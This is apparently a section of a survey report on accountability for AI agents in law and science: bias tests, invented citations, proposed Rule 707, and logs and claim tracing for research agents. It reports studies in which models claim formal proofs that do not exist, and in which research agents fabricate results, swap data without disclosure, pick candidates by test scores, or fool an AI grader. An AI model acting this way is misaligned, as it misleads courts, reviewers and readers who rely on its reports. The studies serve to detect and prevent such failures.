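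The robbery case, in which two men with a knife rob someone on a dark road, is more worrying. One model answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. More than 80% of the effects counted as reliable for both the judge and the volunteer, so a good score on this measure did not rule out a serious bias. Anyone could have found the bias by changing one word and running the case again.

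All four models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results say little about the strongest current ones.

### Translating law into logic

Another approach is to have the model translate a legal text into formal logic and a separate program, called a solver, work out what follows. If $P$ is a contract clause and $H$ is a statement about it, the clause entails the statement when $P$ and not-$H$ cannot both be true. It contradicts the statement when $P$ and $H$ cannot both be true. Otherwise, the clause does not settle whether the statement is true.

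*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tried this on clauses from real nondisclosure agreements. It compared models that answered directly, models that translated the clause and then reported a result as if they had run the solver, and the real solver run on the models' translations. The table gives the share of correct answers. Always answering "open" would have scored 48%.

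| Model | Answered directly | Translated, then reported a result itself | Translated, then the solver ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The paper concludes that formal structure improves accuracy, but it did so for only three of the five models, and the real solver beat the direct answer only with Claude's translations. Some of the solver's poor results come from translations that still didn't run after three repair attempts, including 24% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Llama's.

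The middle column shows the more serious problem for anyone who is accountable for the result. Models often reported that a clause entailed or contradicted a statement, as though they had derived this formally, when the solver found the question open. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding Qwen's invalid code). A reader who saw the symbols and the confident conclusion would have no reason to suspect that no proof existed. A simple remedy for an agent is to run the solver as a separate tool and accept a claim of formal proof only if the log contains the solver's output.

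Even a real proof depends on the assumptions in the translation. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This bars every use except the purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Relabeling the study's examples by strict logic moved 89 of them to "open", including 71 from "entailed". Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels. Lawyers routinely and properly read such assumptions into contracts, so the solver's strict logic isn't the legal standard either.

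Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. They haven't tested the idea, but it would give the lawyer a short question she is qualified to answer.

### Highlighted passages are not reasons

Some legal tools explain a prediction by highlighting the passages that produced it. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on an older language model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation.

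One faithfulness test kept only the highlighted text to check whether the prediction still held, and a second removed that text to check whether the prediction failed. The better technique, MaRC, scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these tests, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random highlights. The other technique, ISR, scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its highlights were hardly better than random ones at preserving the prediction.

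A legal expert then read the highlights from ten cases. In seven cases for MaRC and nine for ISR, the expert found that the highlights neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert, working from the same facts, had picked out whole paragraphs that described the events in order.

MaRC's highlights reflected what drove the prediction but made no sense to a lawyer, which is the reverse of the usual worry that explanations are plausible but unfaithful. The exact numbers mean little because one expert judged only ten cases. But even a well-chosen passage would only identify a fact, and a legal reason also needs the rule that makes the fact matter.

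The researchers had hoped that language models could replace the expert in judging explanations. The best of three open models scored 0.40 for agreement with the expert (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.71.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on cases from the same court and also found human graders stricter than model graders. A prompt written by experts produced more comprehensive reasoning than the alternatives but no more accurate predictions. A court therefore can't judge the quality of a model's reasoning from a vendor's accuracy figures, and long, thorough-looking reasons don't make the outcome more likely to be right.

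A ruling can also fail by leaving out an issue. Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned about 24,000 court judgments into trees of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions. They used the trees to grade whether a model covered the issues and whether it decided them correctly. Giving models a search tool improved their reasoning overall. When models were trained with the trees as a reward, they were correct more often but covered fewer issues.

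If Anna Kovács argues that the payroll record isn't hers and that she had good cause to leave anyway, a ruling that handles good cause perfectly but ignores the record is no use to her. Buyers should ask for separate figures for coverage and correctness.

### Invented citations

Invented citations are the best-known failure of AI in legal work. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. More than three years later, courts are still finding invented citations, and some of the penalties are much heavier.

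Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI-generated citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them. Ending a case hurts the client as well as the lawyer. In July 2026, Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* reported that a court had sanctioned a lawyer over fake citations it suspected came from AI and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

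A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. Although all three had a duty to check the brief, the different outcomes suggest that a court may consider who had a real chance to do so. A firm that records when each lawyer received a draft will find this easier to show.

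These penalties rest on duties that predate AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. She can't transfer that duty to an AI agent or its vendor.

### What a citation check establishes

Software can now catch most invented cases by looking them up. But suppose Anna Kovács's lawyer cites a real decision to show that unpaid wages are good cause for resigning, when the decision concerned a worker whose employer dismissed her. A simple lookup would not catch the error.

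| Question about the citation | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Software looks it up in a court database |
| Are the court, date and quotation right? | Software compares them with the official text |
| Is it still good law? | A database of later decisions, and a lawyer who reads any that criticize it |
| Does it support the sentence that cites it? | A lawyer reads the passage; a second model can flag doubtful ones |
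| Does it apply to these facts? | A lawyer compares the two cases |
| Is there authority on the other side? | A separate search, then a lawyer's judgment |

The lower rows matter more as invented cases become easier to catch. *CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima et al., 2025) had models write the reasoning of US court opinions and argue both sides of a dispute. More than 53% of the outputs from leading models contained irrelevant citations, and more than 60% contained invalid arguments. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but a tool that checks only whether cases exist would not show whether they do.

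Even a citation that passes every row doesn't show that the agent drew its argument from the case. The agent may have settled on a conclusion and then searched for support, as lawyers often do. This is harmless in a brief, but in a ruling or a refusal letter it can hide the real reason for the decision.

### Proposed Rule 707 and AI output as evidence

An agent's output can also enter a case as evidence. Suppose a claimant in a US federal court has an agent analyze 5,000 refusals, and the agent concludes that an agency refuses foreign claimants more often. If a statistician testifies to this, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies. The claimant must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

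The position is less clear if a paralegal only repeats what the agent concluded. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. An agent's analysis would have needed traceable data, measured error rates on similar tasks and a record of how the agent handled the task at issue. The rule would not have required anyone to explain the model's internals.

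The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, while other critics called it overbroad, premature or likely to cause extra litigation. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that "machine-generated" would literally cover a computer printout. Testimony collected by the Advisory Committee (2026) included the complaint that judges would have to translate wording meant for human experts into standards for models and algorithms.

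Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing, because without the rule a party can offer such evidence and the court has no clear test for it. She also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would deal with the printout.

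The committee nevertheless paused the draft and scheduled a meeting with technical experts and practitioners for October 15, 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the meeting is meant to decide whether this rule and a companion draft, Rule 901(c), are needed at all. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. If the committee publishes a new version in August 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the usual timetable.

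Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from reporting what another person told them, to statements by AI. This would close the gap for the police officer, and existing exceptions would still let in some AI evidence. But courts distrust hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. An agent can't take an oath either, though the other side can rerun it with different inputs if somebody has kept the version and the log. A reliability test makes better use of this ability to rerun the agent than a ban with exceptions does. Until a rule exists, anyone who expects to use an agent's analysis in court should plan to bring an expert who can defend it.

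### Whether inspection could reveal an agency's real reasons

Courts can't see into an official's mind, so they examine the record and the official's stated reasons. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could change this. Stated reasons can be unreliable, because people often can't report accurately what influenced them, and experienced officials learn to write reasons that survive review, whatever their real reasons were. Models are also opaque, but he points out that they are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". Inspection might one day reveal a pattern associated with pretext, or show that a model had actually considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed. Courts could then demand less paperwork, because much of it exists only as a substitute for seeing the reasoning.

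Caputo calls this part of his proposal speculative, and his caution is justified because nobody has a validated detector for pretext. A reviewing court that relaxed its demand for records now would lose usable evidence that present methods can't replace.

A harder problem is that the model's reasons are only part of the agency's. Managers chose the system, wrote its instructions and decided what error rate to tolerate, and an official signed the letter. If the managers wanted fewer successful claims and set a strict threshold for "good cause", the model might apply it without any sign of pretext. Caputo recognizes this danger, which he calls value laundering, and would require agencies to record and explain such choices.

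American courts avoid examining officials' minds partly to protect the officials and the independence of their judgment. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and compared him to a judge. Courts still allow such questioning only in unusual cases, such as those with strong evidence of bad faith. An AI agent needs no such protection, so the law could reasonably allow much closer examination of the agent than of the person who signs.

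Caputo's comparison is already right about behavior, since an office can rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed but can't rerun an official's. To detect made-up explanations, he recommends a similar check that compares the factors an explanation cites with the system's behavior in similar cases.

His more practical proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", a file in the record of an agency's decision. It would cover the system's role, data, tests, known weaknesses, changes and responsible officials. An update that substantially changed outcomes, the factors behind them or the treatment of a particular group would require notice and an explanation. If independent auditors had verified the system, courts would presume that its technical parts were reasonable, but a challenger could still prove a specific flaw.

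The dossier is a good idea, but the presumption could cause trouble in individual cases. An audit might correctly find that the benefits agent opens the right payroll record 99.5% of the time. Anna Kovács is in the other 0.5%, and she may have no lawyer to find the flaw. The presumption should therefore cover only the system's general fitness, never whether the agency got the facts of a particular case right. Caputo accepts that his plan fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, since the dossier would then only add paperwork.

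### Checklists for the three uses

Before filing an argument that an agent drafted, the lawyer should:

- open every cited decision in a court database and read the passage that supports her point
- search separately for authority against each main argument, since US professional rules require her to disclose directly adverse controlling decisions that her opponent has missed
- compare every statement of fact with the client's documents
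- list the unstated assumptions that the argument needs, and decide whether she can defend them
- record who checked what, and give everyone who signs enough time to do it.

A court that lets judges use a drafting agent should:

- test it first on closed cases, changing facts that should not matter, such as a victim's occupation
- have the judge write down a provisional view before opening the draft
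- make a list of each side's main arguments from their own filings, and check that the ruling answers them
- apply the same citation checks as it expects from lawyers
- keep the prompts and drafts on systems the court controls, so that the judge can reconstruct what happened if a ruling turns out to contain an error.

A public authority whose agent drafts or makes decisions should:

- state in each decision the facts, the rule and the step that connects them, with a source in the file for every fact
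- keep the file, the log and the model version for as long as the person can appeal
- rerun a sample of cases with nationality and other protected facts changed, before launch and after every update, and rerun the individual file when someone alleges discrimination
- decide the case again if a hidden factor changed the result, instead of writing better reasons for the old decision
- record who chose the thresholds and instructions, and why
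- use findings from inside the model to decide what to test next, and never as the stated ground for a decision.

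## Setting the standard for research workflows

A scientific result has to survive other people's attempts to check it, so they need to know how it came about. Suppose the laboratory agent tries forty coatings for a battery material, one per experiment, and writes a paper about the coating that helped the battery keep its capacity. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a coating with no effect would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. If none of the forty coatings did anything and the experiments were independent, the chance that at least one would still pass that threshold is

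$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

A p-value that would be decent evidence if an agent had tried one coating is almost worthless if it tried forty, and the paper can look the same in both cases.

| What readers need to know | In the battery paper | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent produced the result | Which code, data and settings gave the reported figure? | Code, data, versions, the log, and the seeds that fix a program's random choices |
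| What else it tried | What happened with the other 39 coatings? | A log of every experiment, including failures, and a plan dated before the first one |
| Which evidence supports each claim | Which result or passage shows that the coating helps? | A link from each claim to a result file or a passage |
| Who did what | Who proposed the coating, and who decided which experiment to report? | Instructions, edits and approvals, with names and times |

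Because the EU's AI Act largely exempts research, these demands have to come from journals, funders and colleagues. Many systems can't meet them yet. Of the AI research systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% release their code, which shows how an agent could have produced a number, but only 38% release the seeds and execution traces that would help confirm it did.

### Two AI scientists under test

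Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through stages such as literature review, planning and data preparation, and a human researcher can step in at any of them. The AI Scientist v2 works without human help and explores a branching tree of experiments.

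The researchers invented a task so that neither system could rely on remembered answers. A program has to accept or reject strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The researchers then set up a separate experiment for each of four failures.

One failure is choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets used to test a method. The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when the list showed only names. When the list also showed the best known score for each dataset, the share of choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

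Data leakage occurs when a method learns from the data meant to test it. To detect it, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, which limits a method without leakage to about 80% or 70% accuracy. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Neither system had seen them, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% accuracy in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither.

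Luo and colleagues tested for metric misuse by inventing two equally reasonable accuracy scores. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colors. They corrupted the test labels so that one score came out a few points lower, then checked whether the systems would hide it. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower one. When the instructions listed the color score first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead. The researchers found no sign of deliberate misuse, and the pattern looks more like carelessness than cheating.

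The fourth failure is selection after the fact, in which a system uses test results to choose among its studies. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both rate their own candidate studies and carry the best one forward. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A system that ignored test results when choosing, as it should, would have picked the same candidates as before. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but it did so in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

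This last failure is the most serious because it inflates the number that readers care about most. The laboratory can easily prevent it by having separate software withhold the test data until the agent has committed to one candidate. The laboratory then doesn't need the agent to explain its choice.

### What the paper alone reveals

Luo and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect each failure in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model read either each project's paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

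| Failure | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Failures found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The model did about as well as chance when it was given only the paper. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research.

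The recommendation is sound, but with automatic checks of this quality, a journal could use a flag only as a reason for a person to look at the paper. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a failure, the model would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. A newer model might do better, and the study didn't measure how well human reviewers would do.

The benefit also depends on the logs being unaltered. Data leakage and metric misuse were too rare to fill a test set, so the researchers planted some examples by hand, and for data leakage they edited the logs to match the altered code. An author could just as easily edit a log to remove a failure. A journal that requires logs should therefore ask for them in a form that reveals later changes, such as a chain of hashes deposited with an outside party.

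### The May 2026 talk

In May 2026, Shah told the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver that both systems had made up data and engaged in p-hacking, which means running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome (Library Learning Space, 2026). According to the same source, the team had already posted these results as a preprint, so the talk and the 2025 paper are a single piece of evidence.

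The "made-up data" seems to refer to the undisclosed synthetic datasets, and "p-hacking" to the selection by test results. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* makes a stronger claim, that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. In the 2025 paper, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. That motive is less sinister, but readers of the finished paper are misled either way.

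Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told Science that the findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems come with disclaimers about human oversight at every stage, NDTV reports. Jeff Clune, who works on The AI Scientist, said his team does not advocate publishing the outputs as they are. But a disclaimer helps only if the researcher can find the faults, which is hard to do from the draft alone.

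### Results that no experiment produced

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes plainer fabrication, found in earlier analyses of logs. Agents whose experiments had crashed generated placeholder data and continued reporting as if the analysis had worked. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines a fabrication as a mismatch between a paper's description and what the code does, or between the reported results and those the code produces. This definition is useful because nobody has to decide whether an agent meant to deceive.

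*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two old texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a robustness check that had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 about heredity in the other. No such catalogue existed, and the code contained only 10 and 11 features, with scores that the agent had itself assigned. The report also described coding both texts "in full", although the downloads had been cut off partway. An AI grader gave the report full marks because the grader never compared it with the code.

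*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports fabrication rates of 5% to 8% for OpenAI's Codex and 31% to 36% for Claude Code. Codex often presented its papers as pilot studies, so it had less to fabricate but also less evidence. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per project, and departed from its plans the most. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies agent-written papers in which real numbers are attached to the wrong things. A laboratory can prevent many of these errors by using ordinary software to copy every number and figure from the result files into the paper.

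### The analyses nobody sees

An agent can copy numbers correctly and still choose the wrong ones to copy. Scientists have always been able to try several analyses and publish the most attractive, but each one used to take hours. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an AI assistant runs each one in seconds, may not remember the earlier attempts, and presents each new one as a refinement. Dishonest analysts no longer have to hide their discarded analyses, because these leave no usable record unless the analyst deliberately keeps one.

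The choice of analysis can decide the conclusion. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents different personas and found that they often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with each persona's beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analyzed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between researchers with different ideologies. *ACORN* (2026), a proposal for reporting norms, adds that agents make undeclared assumptions about their users, for example about their political views. The record should therefore include the agent's standing instructions and anything it has stored about its user.

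Miao and colleagues also used the agents' speed to run and log many plausible analyses, and then calculated an m-value, which indicates how extreme a reported result is among them. If the 42 teams had chosen their analyses without regard to the results, about 5% of those analyses should have fallen in the most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. This doesn't prove that teams selected analyses for their results, because the comparison depends on which analyses the agents generate as plausible, and an expert may have a good reason for an unusual choice. But a journal could ask for such a calculation at modest cost.

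A record of every estimate is still not enough, because an agent can reach a different conclusion from similar estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two coding agents were told to look for the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. Across 20 runs each, their estimates barely moved. The share that were clearly negative rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other, which could be chance. But one agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped, mostly because it planned less explicitly what would count as support. The laboratory should therefore make the agent write down its criterion for support before it sees any results, and keep the dated plan.

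### Tracing each claim to its evidence

An earlier version of The AI Scientist claimed in one report to have made training more efficient, but its own results showed that training used 23% more computation and took 18% more time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a log of actions is not enough. The log contained the relevant numbers, but independent evaluators needed hours to discover that they contradicted the claim.

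Rasheed and colleagues propose claim-level auditability, which means linking every important claim to the specific evidence for it. A log, or a history written in the W3C's PROV vocabulary, can show that an agent opened a source before it wrote a sentence. A claim-level record also shows whether the source supports the sentence, contradicts it or merely discusses the same subject. The proposal has four measures:

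$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a complete path to their sources}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{contradiction transparency} = \frac{\text{conflicts between sources that the report mentions}}{\text{all conflicts between its sources}}$$

The fourth, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim from the record and the sources.

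Suppose the battery agent also writes a review whose main claim is "The coating raises the capacity left after 500 charging cycles from 80% to 88%." It retrieved three papers about this claim. A second model scores how strongly each paper supports the claim, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as support.

| Source | What it reports | Relation to the claim | Did the agent cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
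| Paper A | Tests at 25 °C: 88% left with the coating, 80% without | Supports it (0.9) | Yes |
| Paper B | A survey of coatings, with no comparison | Same subject, no support (0.2) | Yes |
| Paper C | Tests at 45 °C: 71% left with or without the coating | Contradicts it | No |

The review also claims that the coating slows side reactions, citing a simulation that supports this (0.7), and that the benefit holds at all normal temperatures, without a citation. Coverage is two claims out of three, and soundness is two citations out of three. Contradiction transparency is zero because the review doesn't mention that papers A and C conflict. If an expert needs 4, 9 and 20 minutes to check the three claims, the audit effort is the average, 11 minutes. The agent would still look diligent in an action log, which would show that it opened all three papers.

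A better version would state that the coating raised the remaining capacity from 80% to 88% at 25 °C, and that another laboratory found no benefit at 45 °C. It would cite papers A and C for these results, and drop paper B and the claim about all temperatures. All three ratios would then reach 100%. Papers A and C may both be right, and a battery maker in a hot country needs to know both results.

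An agent can also score well because its search missed contrary evidence. If it had never found paper C, it would have had no conflict to report, so the laboratory needs a separate search for such evidence. The support scores are themselves a model's judgments. Even a complete set of links for the battery paper would not cover the other 39 coatings, because the paper makes no claims about them, so the reader still needs the log for those. Logs also raised detection from chance to 74% in the study by Luo and colleagues.

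Rasheed and colleagues want verification to take far less effort than producing the report. That standard gets stricter whenever agents get faster, even though nothing has changed for the reader. A fixed limit in minutes per claim would make more sense. The proposal is also untested. An opaque agent scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while a transparent one scores 1 on all three, but these scores come from an illustrative example, not an experiment.

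Like citations in a legal brief, the links don't show that the evidence led the agent to make the claim. But a chemist who wants to use the coating only needs to know whether it works.

### When a computer can check the proof

Mathematics takes this furthest, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how its author found it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics.

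OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 others that needed repairs and called this normal for research at this level.

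The number of failed attempts matters much less here than in the battery example. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and its proofs would be no weaker if it had failed on 40,000. Readers still need the number of failures to judge how good the model is. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many problems it had paid to attempt without success.

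A reader of a checked proof must still find out which statement the computer checked. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. The more likely problem is a correct proof of something other than the advertised theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

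Comparing the statements is usually easy for an expert, but not always. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Somebody also has to run the check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena expects the OpenAI code to pass such tests, but as of November nobody had run them systematically.

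Once the formal statement matches the intended theorem and the code compiles, a reader can accept the theorem without any explanation from the model, but she may still not understand why it is true. Before AI wrote proofs, a team led by Johan Commelin verified a theorem by Peter Scholze "without fully understanding the proof", according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

The check also does not show where the ideas came from. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that two results did not follow the standard procedure, and that a person edited the write-up of one of them for readability. OpenAI disclosed in notes on an earlier set of proofs that people had sometimes picked the best of a few attempts.

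According to Constantin, an independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI wants AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, mathematicians warned that AI companies were threatening the integrity of proof and attribution, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports. Lean can confirm a theorem but not whether someone else deserves part of the credit.

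### Whose enzyme system is it?

The dispute in one biology case is about credit. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* said the system was found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that became the basis of gene editing. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), an agent noticed the repeated stretches of DNA "by eye", and nobody yet knows what the system does.

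Other biologists can look for the repeats in the same DNA, but they can't check how Claude came to find them. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

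| Question | Records that would help | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| How far did people guide the search? | Every instruction to the agents, the choice of databases, earlier searches, and notes on which leads people chose to pursue | Ideas that the scientists discussed but never wrote down |
| Did the Copenhagen work reach the agents? | The team's chats with their dates, a list of the training data, access logs, and the agents' prompts and stored notes | Whether someone at Anthropic heard of the work in another way |
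| Could the agents have found it without that work? | Repeat searches with a model version that predates the chats | That this is what happened |
| Who found it first? | Dated notebooks and sequence files from both teams | Who deserves the credit |

The agents' instructions would be the most informative records. "Look through these databases for anything unusual" is high-level direction, whereas "Look for repeats next to this family of enzymes" gives away much of the answer. Because Anthropic holds most of these records and the chats are confidential, an independent examiner should do the comparison. The agents' own account of how they found the repeats would be weak evidence, for the same reasons that written reasoning is weak evidence elsewhere.

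Even complete records might show that both teams found the system independently, which happens often in science. The biologists would then have to decide how to share the credit, which is a question of scientific custom. Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the instructions with the announcement.

### What journals, conferences and funders require

Most journals require authors to declare their use of AI and hold them responsible for the whole manuscript, according to R&D World. The journals rely mainly on the authors' word. Some treat undisclosed use as misconduct, in the same category as plagiarism.

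| Body | Rule on AI | What it requires about the research itself |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors | Authors must disclose how they used AI, and an AI system can't be an author (since 2023) | A description |
| Science | Authors must disclose AI use in the cover letter and the acknowledgments (since 2023) | The full prompt, the tool and its version |
| NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | Authors must describe a language model that is an important or unusual part of their method (2025) | A checklist on code, data, error bars and computing power, including power spent on experiments left out of the paper |
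| ICLR, another machine-learning conference | Authors must disclose their use of language models (for 2026) | Nothing specific to agents |
| US National Institutes of Health | It rejects applications that AI has substantially developed (since September 2025) | Nothing: the rule concerns the application |
| US National Science Foundation | It encourages applicants to disclose AI use (since 2023) | Nothing: the rule concerns the application |
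| European Commission | Its guidelines ask researchers to state which AI tools they used substantially (since 2024) | A description, not legally binding |

None of these rules requires the log of an agent's run. A prompt is a poor substitute, because an agent may take hundreds of steps after a one-line instruction. The NeurIPS question about unreported experiments comes closest to covering what else the researchers tried, but it is about computing power, not results.

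Requiring logs would also change how review works. The National Institutes of Health and many journals forbid reviewers from putting confidential manuscripts into outside AI tools, and few reviewers will read a thousand pages of logs. So the journal would have to run the automatic checks and send the reviewer a short list of passages to check.

Authors can share their research materials before a rule requires it. *AutoResearch* (2026) comes with its code, seeds, result files and preregistered plan, in a package with a hash that would reveal later changes. But its statement says only that the exact version of the public code "should be identified", and doesn't identify it.

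### A checklist by stage

The table combines the lessons of these studies with two sets of recommendations. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) contains integrity rules for agents, such as applying any tuning equally to all conditions. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls for evidence ledgers and for tracking changes between manuscript versions, including whether authors ran the experiments they promised reviewers. A laboratory with little time should start with the dated plan, the complete log of experiments and the locked test data, because nobody can reconstruct these afterwards.

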